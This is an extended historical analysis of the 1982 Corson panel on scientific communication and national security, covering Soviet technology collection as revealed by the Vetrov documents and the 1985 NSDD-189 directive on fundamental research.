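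By contrast, when the panel looked closely at cases in which the United States had lost critical technology, officials could not show it one that had resulted directly from open scientific communication. Deutch and the five other members of the subpanel reported that every militarily important loss the agencies had specifically traced had happened outside universities and open communication. American basic research had certainly added to Soviet scientific knowledge, but the panel doubted that this would help the Soviet military soon, because Soviet weapons designers were conservative and secrecy separated them from the researchers who best understood Western work.

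What the agencies did have was a set of incidents in which visitors from the Soviet bloc had abused their position as guests. Deutch and colleagues sorted these into four kinds, from the least to the most serious:

1. The visitor's work went beyond the agreed field of study.
2. The visitor accounted poorly for his or her time, or spent too much of it in libraries collecting unrelated information.
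3. The visitor tried to get around the limits on his or her itinerary, whether or not the attempt succeeded.
4. The visitor did something clearly illegal, such as taking part in an intelligence "drop" or trying to examine secure containers.

Only one or two incidents involved clearly illegal acts. The panel found the abuses disturbing but could not link any of them to an improvement in an identifiable Soviet weapon. The subpanel added that American officials and universities had sometimes made abuse easier by handling visitors badly.

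These categories measure misconduct, which is a poor guide to how much a visitor learned. A visitor who kept to an approved project in a chip laboratory might take home far more useful knowledge than one who copied articles in the library, but would not be counted. The intelligence agencies told the subpanel that they worried about such visitors too.

### Reasons for concern

Only a small percentage of the several thousand Soviet citizens who came on exchanges each year had known links to an intelligence service. But the share with intelligence tasks was significantly higher among the scientific visitors, and the agencies had identified a substantial number of such visitors in IREX's programme for graduate students and young faculty. Deutch and colleagues gave no percentages in the public version of their memorandum, so outsiders could not tell how much higher the share was.

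Soviet interest in universities had been growing since the late 1970s, and the agencies also expected it to keep growing. They believed American universities were doing more work on manufacturing processes, and that collectors would turn to campuses as the government closed other channels. The panel agreed that the danger might grow but thought nobody could usefully forecast by how much. If the Soviets concentrated on basic science, any military benefit would take years, and by then they could probably get the same knowledge from other countries. The other channels were also far from closed.

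The panel acknowledged that its evidence was weak. The Technology Transfer Intelligence Committee had begun to study the problem only in late 1981. It had mostly collected separate incidents and had not organised them to show how much scientists had contributed compared with other sources. The panel pointed out that tracing a technology from laboratory to product is difficult even within one country, where a researcher can interview everyone involved. It called its failure to find military damage "open to varying interpretations".

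### Senior scientists and returning Americans

The subpanel found that the flow of knowledge favored the Soviet side most when the visitors were less skilled. Exchanges of advanced professionals were considerably more balanced, both in science and in intelligence collection, although the Soviet Union might still have gained some advantage by selecting and briefing its visitors. These exchanges were probably more balanced because senior scientists have their own results to discuss, while students mostly learn from their hosts.

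This finding favours exchanges of senior scientists, such as the interacademy programme, over programmes for young scholars. But a balanced exchange can still be risky, because it can include something the United States would rather have kept. Officials had worried about the Soviet Academy's nominees for 1980 at least as much as about IREX's young scholars.

According to Deutch and colleagues, American participants had also provided "significant intelligence reporting of Soviet military technology". The public memorandum contains no examples, so its readers could not weigh this gain against the losses. This reporting also gave Soviet officials good reason to suspect American visitors of spying.

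The agencies warned that visits outside the official programmes would be much harder to monitor. If Washington cancelled an official exchange and some of the same people then came on private invitations, it would lose a source of intelligence and its best means of watching the visitors.

### The costs of control

The panel also argued that broad controls would do harm and might not work. Universities train new scientists by having them do research, so restricting research in a field also restricts training in it. Universities had never set up the kind of controls that companies used to keep outsiders away from their secrets. Technology companies depended on universities for consultants and new staff. Executives told the panel that they accepted secrecy in defence contracts, but feared that stricter export controls would obstruct communication between their own offices in America, Europe and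 Asia. Many asked the government to identify the technologies it wanted to protect, explain the danger, and lift the controls promptly once the American lead had gone.

The National Academies panel noted that the United States had a monopoly on only a fraction of all technology, so even perfect American controls would close just one of many channels. Other countries would also make the same discoveries in time. The panel gave the example of the atomic bomb, whose use revealed its basic character. Even without Soviet espionage, trained physicists could have guessed much of the rest from known theory. The panel thought the most important fact about a technology was probably that it existed, because governments that knew this could fund their own programmes with confidence.

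The panel conceded that turning theory into a working device was much harder. The example supports the panel's case against trying to keep scientific ideas secret, but does little to show that governments cannot protect know-how. For know-how, the panel relied more on the difficulty of controlling a campus, where foreign visitors attended lectures and seminars and talked with students. Universities had neither the staff nor the systems to follow them.

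The panel called its preferred strategy "security by accomplishment" and contrasted it with "security by secrecy". The United States would accept that its rivals learned from its science and would stay ahead by applying that science faster. For example, if American engineers make ten improvements a year and Soviet engineers make eight, two of which come from open American research, the American lead grows by two a year. A control that blocks half of what the Soviets learn from this research reduces the Soviet total to seven. But if the control also slows American work by more than 10 percent, the lead grows more slowly than it would without the control.

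In *Improving the Current System*, the report's chapter on reforms, the National Academy of Sciences panel complained that no agency was responsible for collecting data on what controls cost. Agencies did not even keep adequate records of how often they had refused visits or applied export controls to research.

The strategy also assumed that Americans would put new science to use faster than their rivals. The panel thought American industry was better at absorbing new technology, but noted in a footnote that some people disagreed, arguing that the Soviet Union redesigned its weapons more often and could therefore bring new technology into service sooner. The panel had not been able to examine this argument, although it could have undermined the whole strategy. A country that invents more slowly but equips its forces more quickly could benefit more from open research than the country that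 pays for it.

### Open, classified and grey-area research

The panel divided university research into three categories. It recommended no restrictions on access or communication for the vast majority of research, applied as well as basic. It said the government should consider classifying government-supported research that would demonstrably lead to military products in a short time, and that each university should decide whether to accept such work. The third category was a few grey areas, where research was sensitive but classification was not appropriate. These were most likely in fields where discoveries quickly reached practical use.

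The panel recommended that the government restrict university research only if the technology involved met all four of these criteria:

1. It "is developing rapidly, and the time from basic science to application is short".
2. It has direct military uses that officials can identify, or it is dual-use and concerns "process or production-related techniques".
3. Its transfer "would give the U.S.S.R. a significant near-term military advantage".
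4. The United States is the only source of information about it, or any friendly countries that could also be sources have control systems "as secure as ours".

The panel gave two examples of research that should stay free of controls. Work on monoclonal antibodies, laboratory-made proteins used in medicine, was advancing quickly, but the panel saw no way it could produce a significant military advance. The science of aerodynamic design had obvious military importance, but the field was mature, changed slowly, and was unlikely to give the Soviets a near-term advantage.

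The criteria improved on the Bucy report's five questions by including a rule for combining the answers, under which a technology stayed open if it failed any one criterion. The panel also set this threshold high to account for the drawbacks of controls, so officials did not have to estimate them in each case.

### Applying the criteria to a chip project

Suppose a university laboratory has a Defense Department contract to develop a better way of etching fine circuits onto silicon. A Soviet engineer asks to join the project for nine months.

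The project meets the first criterion if chip makers are likely to adopt the results within a year or two. It also meets the second, because chips are dual-use and the research concerns a manufacturing process. A project that studied only the physics of silicon would fail the second criterion unless it had an identifiable direct military application.

The third criterion requires knowledge of Soviet industry. The Soviets had already acquired hundreds of Western machines for making chips, so an engineer who returned with the missing steps might improve military production quickly. But if Soviet factories lacked a machine the process required, or already had a process just as good, the near-term advantage would be small. The panel did not define "near-term" in years, but Hilts (1982) reported in the Washington Post article *Panel Discounts Scientific Security Leaks* that it meant within five.

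Finally, the government would have to find out whether anyone else knew the process. If a Japanese company did, officials would need to compare Japan's controls with America's. The panel wrote that the efforts of CoCom members varied widely. Read strictly, the fourth criterion would therefore rule out restrictions whenever an ally with weaker controls had the same knowledge, which is reasonable because the Soviet engineer could learn it there.

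The laboratory's researchers could judge the first two criteria themselves. Judging the other two required intelligence about Soviet factories and foreign controls that neither the researchers nor the official managing their contract would normally have.

Nikolay Umnov's proposed visit to Stanford would probably not have met the test for restrictions, and the university could then have hosted him freely. His host said that Americans had learned much of their robotics from the Russians, so the United States was not the only source of information about how robots move.

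### The limited controls

If the etching project met all four criteria and did not need classification, the panel would have allowed at most two restrictions, both written into the research contract.

- **Participation.** The contract could bar citizens of named countries from working directly on the project. The university would not have to keep them out of its buildings or classes.
- **Publication.** The researchers would send certain manuscripts to the funding agency when they submitted them to a publisher. The agency would have 60 days to ask for changes, but the university would keep the right to publish.

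The Soviet engineer could therefore attend lectures and walk through the laboratory, but could not join the team. The panel thought the danger came from long immersion in a research programme, and that a casual look at equipment or data mattered little. Bucy's task force had worried most about repeated contact for the same reason. The rule was also easier to enforce than the State Department's conditions for Umnov, which required hosts to control what he saw and discussed.

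The engineer might still try to join a privately funded project in the next laboratory. Corson explained that the government could restrict the visitor's visa and ask the university to report any such attempt it learned of. The university would not have to watch the visitor. He also acknowledged that the government would have considerable power in any discussion about publication, since it could classify the research or cancel the contract.

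The panel preferred contracts to export controls because researchers would know the rules before they began. It wanted the government to stop using export controls for grey-area research it funded, and to count the restrictions it imposed. It also called for a drastic cut in the 700-page list of militarily critical technologies.

### Changes to the exchanges

The panel wanted to keep the exchanges but give hosts more control over who came. In the interacademy programme, the receiving side would invite at least half the visitors based on their publications and other evidence of competence. Either side could cancel if the other sent different people or used the programme for spying. The IREX programme would exclude militarily sensitive fields by formal agreement and reserve some places for fields in which the two countries were roughly equal.

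These proposals followed from the finding about senior scientists, since hosts would mostly invite people they expected to learn from. But the American academy had rarely been able to get the Soviet scientists it asked for, and the panel did not explain why Moscow would now agree to send them.

The panel urged the administration to judge each joint programme between the two governments on scientific merit as well as foreign policy. It mentioned plasma physics and condensed-matter physics as fields in which Soviet scientists had much to offer. It also suggested that a group of academics advise COMEX, so that the people who screened visits would understand research better.

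The panel was less concerned about China than about the Soviet Union. It judged that China, as of 1982, was much less able than the Soviet Union to turn advanced technology into weapons, and that there was little danger of its cooperating with Soviet intelligence. It therefore favoured lighter export controls on cooperation with China. About 6,000 Chinese students were then at American universities with the US government's encouragement, and the panel thought it inconsistent that the State Department had asked some universities to report on the students' research.

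### Could the agencies have missed the losses?

Critics could answer that the panel found little harm because American intelligence agencies were bad at detecting it. As a rough illustration, suppose ten Soviet visitors had each brought home something that improved a weapon, and the agencies had a one-in-ten chance of discovering each case. The chance of discovering none of them would have been about 35 percent. With 30 such visitors, it would have fallen to about 4 percent. With ten visitors and a one-in-two chance of discovering each case, it would have been about one in a thousand.

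The agencies probably had little chance of detecting losses through universities, because they had concentrated on espionage and illegal trade. A visitor can carry know-how home without leaving the physical evidence that a stolen document or smuggled machine does. Deutch and colleagues had seen "no meaningful intelligence data" on how well the Soviet system moved collected information into military use. They compared the search for losses through universities to looking for a needle in a haystack.

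On the other hand, the agencies had a strong reason to show the panel their best cases, and six of its members could see the most secret material. The panel also knew the CIA's white paper of April 1982, which described the visitor who had studied fuel-air explosives. Since the panel reported no benefit to any identifiable Soviet weapon, it presumably thought this case did not show one.

The evidence therefore makes it unlikely that exchanges caused many obvious military losses, but it cannot rule out several hidden ones. The evidence for the panel's comparison between channels is stronger. Losses through espionage and trade were well documented, so the government had good reason to deal with those first, even if it was missing some losses through science.

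The objection does more damage to the panel's criteria, which put the burden of proof on the government. To restrict research, the government had to show that its transfer would give the Soviets a significant near-term advantage. This was hard to do because it knew little about how Soviet institutes used American research. The panel could defend its choice by arguing that controls would harm American research whether or not there was a hidden loss to prevent. But officials who thought one serious loss would be a disaster were unlikely to accept that risk to avoid the harm from controls.

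Later evidence from the panel's staff is mixed. In *Remarks for the NAS/CSIS Meeting on "Scientific Openness and National Security"*, Wallerstein (2003) recalled that the Soviets had sent agents to scientific meetings and placed supposed students on campuses. He said these and other efforts were "in some cases fairly successful", but he gave no examples and did not distinguish open channels from secret ones. He still thought the panel had been right about openness on campus.

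### The Pentagon's response

Corson met Defense Secretary Caspar Weinberger the week the report came out. He told Hilts that Weinberger was "torn between his impulses" towards openness and staff reports of a large outflow from the universities. Corson said there was "simply no evidence" of such an outflow. His statement was blunter than the report, which acknowledged a flow of basic science to the Soviet Union and large gaps in the evidence about its military effects.

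The Pentagon continued to intervene at scientific meetings. In November 1982, by Corson's account, it withdrew invited papers on blue-green lasers from an Optical Society meeting in Tucson. The department also assigned a new body under Richard Perle to settle export control disputes. According to Physics Today, a group led by Perle's deputy Stephen Bryen would handle disagreements over the review of scientific papers. The department set aside about $2 million for this body in 1983 and $10 million in 1984.

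In March 1984 defense officials proposed their own category between open and classified research. They called it "sensitive" and estimated that it would include less than 1 percent of the basic research they funded. Physics Today's *Pentagon lowers heat on science secrecy* describes the rules, which went further than Corson's panel had suggested.

| Research paid for by the department | Corson panel, 1982 | Pentagon proposal, March 1984 |
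|---|---|---|
| Not sensitive | No restrictions | Department receives the paper when the author submits it to a journal |
| Sensitive basic research | Review during the 60 days after submission; agency may ask for changes | Review for 60 days before submission; department may ask for changes |
| Sensitive applied research | Same as for basic research | Review for 90 days before submission; department may change or block the paper |

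The presidents of Stanford, Caltech and MIT wrote that their universities could not accept contracts that required government approval to publish. Richard DeLauer, the under secretary who oversaw research, also opposed the plan and called restrictions on unclassified research "crazy". He feared that contract officers would label too much work sensitive.

His deputy, Edith Martin, had defended the "sensitive" category in April. On 24 May she told a House hearing that the administration would control fundamental research only through classification and would not restrict unclassified work. A presidential directive adopted much the same rule in 1985. The government thus accepted the panel's view that most research should be open, but rejected its proposed grey area.

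### Later criticism of the criteria

Leo Young, a Pentagon research director who had briefed Corson's panel, called its criteria "excellent conceptually but impractical". He thought they left too much to the discretion of military contract officers, who knew more about products than about basic science. These officers usually relied on the list of militarily critical technologies, which the panel had found too long to be useful.

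Corson had anticipated part of this problem. In February 1983 he explained that the official who decided to fund a project often did not write the contract, and that the person who did added restrictions to avoid trouble. He suggested clearer policy from the top and training for contract officers, but admitted that he did not know how else to solve the problem.

By May 1984 he had doubts about the grey area. He told the House hearing that agencies were extending it to more and more fields they called "critical", "sensitive" or "emerging", and that it might be unworkable. The alternative was to have only open and classified research. He expected this to help science, but thought the government would still worry about leaks and turn to export controls. He also expected major universities to abandon fields the government classified. Paul Gray, the president of MIT, blamed the Pentagon for the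 failure and said that universities had considered the panel's proposal "a workable middle ground".

Wallerstein and Lawrence McCray, who had both worked for the panel, found in a follow-up study that the government still had no reliable way to assess the damage from open scientific communication. A 1985 Harvard report, whose introduction appeared in The Harvard Crimson as *The introduction to the Shattuck Report on government restrictions on academic research*, complained that agencies were now reviewing manuscripts on subjects unrelated to national security. Universities had an interest in making this complaint, but it matched what Corson had told Congress.

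In 2003 Wallerstein also criticised the universities, saying they had "sought to have it both ways" since the Cold War, taking large amounts of public money while resisting codes of conduct and other efforts to address how foreign researchers might use their training in their home countries.

In a paper for the National Academies' *Dual Use Research of Concern in the Life Sciences* (2017), Michael Imperiale and David Relman argued that some research on dangerous organisms also belonged in the grey area and might need restrictions. Imperiale added that the United States no longer had the technological lead it had in the 1980s, and suggested temporarily slowing access to dangerous information. Other participants in the debate replied that scientists in other countries could now publish the same information.

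Both sides had a point. A smaller American lead weakens the case for security by accomplishment, because the country can no longer count on staying ahead of those who learn from its research. But it also means the United States is less often the only source of a technology, so less research meets the fourth of the original criteria and restricting American scientists achieves less.

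## What Soviet records published in 1985 showed about collection

In September 1985 the US government published figures from Soviet records of the Western technology the Soviet Union had collected. Three years earlier the Corson panel had found that very little of it came through universities and open science, but American agencies could tell the panel almost nothing about what happened inside the Soviet system. The new figures covered who had asked for the technology, who had supplied it and how useful Soviet officials thought it was.

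### How the records reached the West

Many of the figures probably came from Vladimir Vetrov, an engineer and KGB colonel. He worked for the KGB's Directorate T, which collected foreign science and technology through officers known as Line X, and he evaluated what they sent home. According to Oleson (2024), Prévost, a Frenchman with ties to the French counter-espionage service, had once helped Vetrov hide an incident from Soviet officials in Paris. Vetrov later volunteered to spy for the French, who gave him the code name Farewell.

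The main first-hand American account is *Duping the Soviets*, published in the CIA's journal *Studies in Intelligence* by Weiss, who worked on the National Security Council staff under President Reagan. He writes that Vetrov acted for ideological reasons and photographed 4,000 KGB documents. They included summaries of what Directorate T had wanted, obtained and failed to obtain, and the names of more than 200 Line X officers in the West. President François Mitterrand told Reagan about the source at the Ottawa summit in July 1981, and the material then went to the CIA.

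Weiss had suspected an organised Soviet collection effort since the early 1970s, but intelligence officials had told him there was no evidence of one, so he had some reason to stress how much the documents revealed. In January 1982 he proposed that the CIA feed the Soviets altered versions of products on their lists. By his account, faulty chips ended up in Soviet military equipment and flawed turbines on a gas pipeline. If so, some items that Soviet ministries later counted as gains were defective.

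At about the same time, Vetrov stabbed a fellow KGB officer to death in a Moscow park. Investigators then discovered his spying. Weiss dates his execution to 1983. Western governments used his information to expel or expose about 200 Soviet intelligence officers and their sources.

Defense Secretary Caspar Weinberger released the public figures on 18 September 1985 in the Office of the Secretary of Defense's *Soviet Acquisition of Militarily Significant Western Technology* (1985). The CIA probably wrote it. Robert Gates, the agency's deputy director for intelligence, sent copies to several outsiders that day with a covering note, catalogued as *Letter to (Sanitized) from Robert M. Gates* (1985). He did not name the authors but told recipients that "you may find the graphics and style familiar".

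The 1985 paper did not mention Vetrov and attributed its information only to the United States and its allies. Some of its figures describe the five-year plan that began in 1981. Vetrov lost his access about a year into that plan, so the figures probably also relied on other sources or on projections from earlier trends. The paper included statistics and examples, but the Soviet documents remained secret, so outsiders could not check how officials had chosen or interpreted those documents. The Pentagon was also openly using the figures to argue for stricter controls.

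### From a request to a yearly report

The VPK, the commission that coordinated Soviet weapons production, ran the collection effort as a cycle:

1. A design bureau in one of 12 industries asked for a Western document or piece of hardware.
2. The VPK turned the requests it approved into formal requirements. Each one specified the item, its priority, the ministry that wanted it, the likeliest source and a budget.
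3. The VPK assigned the requirement to the KGB, the GRU, an East European intelligence service or one of at least four other Soviet agencies, sometimes to several at once.
4. The collectors delivered what they found to a clearing house inside the GKNT, which Air & Space Forces Magazine calls the Technical Center.
5. The ministries evaluated the material, and the VPK compiled a yearly report on the items obtained, the requirements satisfied and the roubles saved. It sent the report to the top of the government and the Communist Party, with copies to the collectors.

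The Office of the Secretary of Defense published three examples.

| Item wanted | Requested by | Budget | Collector | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| IBM 370 computer documents, mid-1970s | Radio industry | – | KGB | Soviet engineers copied the design for their Ryad computers |
| Computer memory for cruise missiles, late 1970s | Aviation, communications and electronics industries | 170,000 roubles | KGB | – |
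| American tester for memory chips, early 1980s | Electronics industry | 4.5 million roubles | Ministry of Foreign Trade and KGB | Soviet engineers copied the tester and saved several hundred person-years of work |

The VPK reserved about half a billion roubles a year for such purchases. In the early 1980s it issued more than 3,500 requirements a year, and the collectors met about a third of them wholly or partly. Weiss gives a much higher success rate, two-thirds to three-quarters, for the KGB's Line X. The KGB may have done better than the other collectors, or Weiss may have counted requirements that took several years to meet.

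The collectors obtained 6,000 to 10,000 pieces of hardware and about 100,000 documents a year. Soviet military researchers used about half of the hardware but only a fifth of the documents.

### How far to trust the savings

Soviet officials estimated that one of their biggest successes, obtaining documents on the American F-18 fighter, had saved their aviation and radar industries five years and 35 million roubles in developing a new radar. For 1976–80 they recorded savings of at least 1.4 billion roubles on selected projects.

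These estimates came from the ministries that had requested the items. A manager who admitted that an expensive purchase had been useless would have weakened the ministry's next request. The collectors also benefited from favorable reports. The Office of the Secretary of Defense acknowledged that Soviet managers usually inflated savings to make themselves look important, but still considered the totals conservative because they mostly left out capital costs and counted each saving for only one year. Some errors therefore raised the totals while others lowered them, and nobody outside the Soviet government could tell which effect was larger.

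Even at face value, the savings were modest. Over the same five years, the VPK recorded savings of 1.4 billion roubles but set aside about 2.5 billion for collection. The comparison is rough because the VPK may not have spent the whole fund, the savings covered only some projects, and research savings do not include the value of better weapons. The Soviet figures were also far below what American officials had been telling Congress. In 1984 Air & Space Forces Magazine reported "conservative" estimates that Western technology had saved Moscow well over $100 billion in military research and development. At the Pentagon's own conversion rate, 1.4 billion roubles was about $2.2 billion. The larger estimate may have covered several decades, but that would not easily explain the gap.

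### What the academic bodies collected

The Academy of Sciences, the GKNT, and the State Committee for Foreign Economic Relations (GKES) were the three collectors that dealt mainly with science and open contacts. Together they met about 20 percent of the fully satisfied requirements, but they accounted for only about 5 percent of the acquisitions that Soviet officials judged most significant for military research. The intelligence services met 60 to 70 percent of all satisfied requirements and had a part in about 90 percent of the most significant acquisitions.

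In 1976–80 the collectors fully satisfied about 3,500 requirements, of which the three academic bodies met roughly 700. Soviet officials ranked 5 to 10 percent of the 3,500, or 175 to 350, as most significant. The academic bodies' 5 percent share of those was 9 to 18, or only about two to four a year. These figures imply that a requirement met by the intelligence services was five or six times as likely to be ranked among the most significant as one met by the academic bodies.

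These percentages also leave out a second Soviet programme, which bought factory machines in bulk through legal and illegal trade. The programme acquired more than 2,500 major pieces of equipment for making microelectronics. The Office of the Secretary of Defense credited this equipment with much of the Soviet progress in microelectronics, and thought the Western lead had shrunk from 10 or 12 years to between four and six. Because the Ministry of Foreign Trade and the intelligence services ran this programme, the academic bodies' share of everything the Soviet military gained from the West was probably below 5 percent.

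### Why exchanges could account for more or less than 5 percent

The VPK credited each acquisition to an organisation, regardless of how the technology was obtained. The 5 percent is therefore the share credited to three Soviet bodies, and the share that came through exchanges could have been higher or lower.

Scientific and academic exchanges may have contributed more than the records show, because the KGB's Line X officers used them as cover and whatever those officers brought back counted as a KGB success. Weiss describes a Soviet agricultural delegation of about 100 people in the 1970s, a third of whom were known or suspected intelligence officers. John McMahon, the CIA's deputy director, said that a growing number of intelligence officers were training in science so that they could pose as exchange scientists. The GRU seems to have used academic cover less than the KGB.

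The 5 percent also omits information from seven scientific meetings that the Office of the Secretary of Defense listed as sources of useful military information. The VPK credited all seven to the intelligence services, four to the KGB and three to the GRU. Soviet officials considered some of this information among their most significant acquisitions.

The records would also tend to omit know-how. A requirement had to describe something a collector could deliver and an official could mark as fulfilled, such as a document or a machine. A metallurgist who came home from an American laboratory with better judgement about running a furnace might not have satisfied any requirement.

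Exchanges could also have contributed less than 5 percent, because the three bodies had many other ways to collect. They worked worldwide, attended business as well as academic meetings, and sometimes shared assignments with the KGB. They obtained a powerful acoustic vibrator used in developing sonar for submarines and ships, and they helped the Ministry of Foreign Trade obtain a precision measuring machine that several industries copied. A visiting scholar could hardly have carried either device home. If a GKNT official bought an instrument in Western Europe, the purchase would have counted toward the 5 percent even though no exchange was involved.

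The exact share is therefore unknown, but it was probably small, because the most valuable acquisitions the Pentagon described were mostly internal documents on American fighters, missiles and torpedoes, which campus visitors would rarely have seen.

### Universities and conferences as targets

Between the late 1970s and the early 1980s, the number of American academic centres that Soviet collection orders named as sources rose from about 20 to more than 60. The VPK mainly wanted applied technology and engineering from them. It sought new alloys and powdered metals from Carnegie-Mellon, Cincinnati, Kentucky and others, and research relevant to laser and particle-beam weapons from Denver, MIT and Princeton. The GKNT issued separate requirements to universities, mainly for basic research.

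The increase in university targets measures what Soviet officials wanted, which may differ from what they got. Their requirements overall were growing by about 15 percent a year, enough to triple in eight years. This general growth could account for much of the rise in university targets, though probably not all of it. Some of these universities were also defence contractors. MIT ranked 71st among American contractors by the value of its contracts, but 13th by how often Soviet orders named it. Some of the interest in MIT may therefore have concerned its defence work more than its ordinary teaching and research.

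The Office of the Secretary of Defense found that the universities where the VPK sought information roughly matched those that Soviet-bloc scientists with related backgrounds visited. This is weak evidence of spying, because an honest metallurgist would want to visit the best metallurgy department, and the VPK would want information from the same place. The Pentagon conceded that it had little data showing that Soviet officials had told particular scientists to collect information for military projects.

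It also gave no example of a visitor whose stay at a university had improved a particular weapon. Officials still most often cited the case of Sergei Gubin, who had studied fuel-air explosives at Michigan. Air & Space Forces Magazine added that Soviet development and testing of such weapons increased markedly after Gubin went home. But he had probably worked on them before going to Michigan, so the increase may have had other causes.

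The evidence on conferences is better. The VPK named at least 35 around the world as possible sources, often in advance, so Soviet collectors attended them deliberately. A conference on radar helped Soviet engineers improve circuits for satellite radars, and one on integrated optics helped them plan new fibre-optic devices. Soviet officials estimated that the conferences had saved them about 100 person-years of work, while the F-18 documents alone had probably saved more than 1,000.

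### How Soviet weapons makers used what they got

According to the Office of the Secretary of Defense, Western documents and hardware helped almost every Soviet military research project, or more than 5,000 a year, in the early 1980s. Soviet rules help explain this figure, since they required officials to compare every major project with the best Western equivalent before approving it. Several thousand projects reached a higher "technical level", which could mean a large or small improvement. In more than a thousand, engineers shortened or skipped a stage of research. Western information changed the direction of only about a hundred projects a year, though it also prompted several hundred new ones.

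The Pentagon judged that, despite this collection, the basic time the Soviet Union needed to field an advanced weapon had stayed about the same, though the weapons themselves had become better. It thought the main Soviet weakness was in getting advanced devices into mass production.

Alexander had explained in 1982 why university science was slow to reach Soviet weapons. Designers worked through a fixed series of stages, and each stage left less room for new ideas. They also had to deliver what they had promised, which gave them another reason to avoid untried technology. American engineers who examined the SA-6 anti-aircraft missile found a simple engine with no system for controlling fuel flow. This reduced the missile's performance somewhat but left fewer parts to fail. The missile also shared components with other Soviet missiles that had entered service over more than ten years.

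Civilian scientists mostly contributed before weapon development began, by testing whether a new idea could work. After that, they usually received only narrow problems, often without learning what the answer was for. The defence ministries' own research was about ten times as large as the civilian contribution. Large experimental programmes were an exception. Academy institutes made up about half of the 20 to 30 main organisations working on high-energy lasers and particle beams, so a visitor's knowledge could have mattered more there.

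Secrecy was another obstacle. Alexander wrote that Soviet scientists with close ties to military research found it almost impossible to travel abroad. A designer from the Yakovlev aircraft bureau had told him at the Paris Air Show that only people working on civilian projects could come. But American intelligence officials described most Soviet exchange scholars as scientists who did military-related work at home. Both accounts may be partly right, because many Academy institutes did some military work and a scientist could contribute to it without holding a secret post. Still, the people who could best use an American's discovery in a weapon were often unlikely to meet that American.

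Soviet designers were cautious about unproven technology, but a fighter radar in American service was much less risky to copy than an idea from a university laboratory, because American engineers had already shown that it worked. In 1984 American intelligence agencies reported that Soviet designers trusted Western technology enough to adopt much of it without the extensive tests they gave their own. This helps explain why stolen weapons documents were worth so much more to them than academic research.

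The figures also count against part of the Bucy report, which had called finished products a poor way to transfer technology. Most VPK requirements appear to have been for hardware alone. Soviet engineers copied Intel's 8080A microprocessor so closely that they reused most of its part number. The Office of the Secretary of Defense concluded that protecting dual-use products mattered as much as protecting know-how. However, lists of requirements favour things that someone can buy or steal. Many of the items were also machines for making or testing chips, which Bucy's task force had wanted to control. The Pentagon expected copying to become much harder as chips grew more complex.

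### The 1984 assessment of space technology

A secret assessment, the Director of Central Intelligence's *Potential for the Transfer of US Space Technology to the Soviet Union* (1984, declassified in 2021), gave scientific cooperation more weight. It presented the joint view of the American intelligence agencies, which wrote it to advise on space projects with Western Europe and Japan, such as a planned space station. The agencies feared these projects would leak American technology to Moscow.

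The agencies called Soviet scientific cooperation with the West since the mid-1960s, especially with the United States and France, a "significant source of technology transfer". They believed the Soviet Union used all of its technical delegations to collect intelligence. Their main example was France, which had carried out more than 75 joint space projects with the Soviet Union over two decades. One project gave Soviet engineers the components of an imaging system used on the Salyut-7 space station.

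This does not necessarily contradict the 5 percent figure, because the agencies gave no percentage for cooperation and a small channel can still be significant. Joint space projects also involved years of building and handling equipment, which made them more like the industrial partnerships that had worried Bucy than like a scholar's stay at a university. The claim about delegations was very broad. The agencies reported that the Soviet government treated all collection for the VPK as an intelligence operation, even when the Academy did it. If so, every delegation had a possible intelligence role, but that does not show how much any particular delegation learned.

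The agencies considered open publications the largest and most important source of American space technology. More than half of what the Soviet intelligence services acquired on aerospace was unclassified. In June 1982 NASA released data on how the space shuttle's heat shield had performed in flight. NASA estimated that the data could have saved the Soviet programme $750 million. Item for item, stolen technology had more effect on Soviet weapons, but open sources contributed more overall because they supplied so much material. According to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *How the Secrets Moved East*, a French official who studied Vetrov's papers found it absurd that Soviet spies were getting their information largely from open sources.

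The assessment also helps explain why American agencies had found it so hard to trace technology into weapons. A new technology usually appeared in a Soviet weapon five to ten years after the Soviets acquired it, although some recent cases had taken only two or three. Much of what visitors learned in the late 1970s would not have appeared in any weapon by 1982, when the Corson panel was looking for examples.

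The agencies did not consider what the United States would lose by avoiding joint projects. Like Bucy's task force, they examined only the risks.

### What this did to the panel's finding

The Soviet figures support the panel's ranking of the channels. In 1982 a senior intelligence official estimated that intelligence services were involved in about 70 percent of acquisitions and that exchanges accounted for very few. According to the VPK's records, the intelligence services accounted for 60 to 70 percent of all satisfied requirements and about 90 percent of the most important acquisitions.

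But this may not be independent confirmation. The United States had learned of Vetrov in July 1981, and by February 1982 the CIA was describing the VPK as the central director of Soviet collection. The official may have taken the 70 percent figure from the same Soviet documents Vetrov supplied, and the panel may not have known the source.

The Soviet records seem to weaken the panel's broader claim that open scientific communication had contributed very little to the loss of technology. About 90 percent of the documents the Soviets collected each year were unclassified, and Western governments probably had no controls on about 30 percent of the most significant acquisitions. Some of these uncontrolled acquisitions were ordinary commercial products, and many of the most useful open documents came from NASA and the Defense Department, so universities were responsible for only part of the loss.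 Still, the panel had seen no case in which open scientific communication led directly to a loss of critical technology, but the Soviet records contained several cases from conferences.

The panel had questioned whether the Soviet system passed collected information to military engineers, and had seen no meaningful data on it. The records showed that the VPK required ministries to report on this every year, and the reports described thousands of projects that had benefited. Even if managers exaggerated many of the benefits, the panel had failed to find military gains partly because American intelligence knew so little.

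The panel's conclusion about university visits still held, though with less certainty than the 5 percent figure might suggest. The new evidence most weakened the panel's advice to leave nearly all applied research open, because the VPK mainly wanted applied work from American universities. It did less to weaken the case for open basic research, since Soviet scientists could read most of that research in journals even if visits were restricted.

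## The 1985 rule on basic research and the return of exchanges

Three days after the Pentagon released its figures on Soviet collection, President Reagan settled much of the dispute over university research in the scientists' favour. He did so through the *National Policy on the Transfer of Scientific, Technical and Engineering Information*, usually called National Security Decision Directive 189 or NSDD-189. The directive is dated 21 September 1985, and the administration announced it on 27 September. That November, the United States and the Soviet Union signed their first general exchange agreement since the 1970s.

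### Open or classified

The directive covers federally funded fundamental research at colleges, universities and laboratories. It defines fundamental research as basic and applied research "the results of which ordinarily are published and shared broadly within the scientific community". It excludes proprietary research and industrial work such as design and production, whose results companies or governments usually keep to themselves.

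The results of fundamental research were to stay unrestricted "to the maximum extent possible". If national security required control, the funding agency had to classify the work. It had to decide whether to do so before awarding the money, and to review its projects periodically. It could not restrict how researchers carried out or reported unclassified work, "except as provided in applicable U.S. Statutes".

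The directive left out the Corson panel's grey area of sensitive but unclassified research, in which agencies could have reviewed manuscripts and limited who took part. An agency now had to either classify such a project, which would probably drive it off many campuses, or leave it open. Reagan's advisers cited the panel's finding that universities were a minor source of technology losses. They also warned that a larger problem might develop as universities, industry and government worked more closely together, but they created no control milder than classification.

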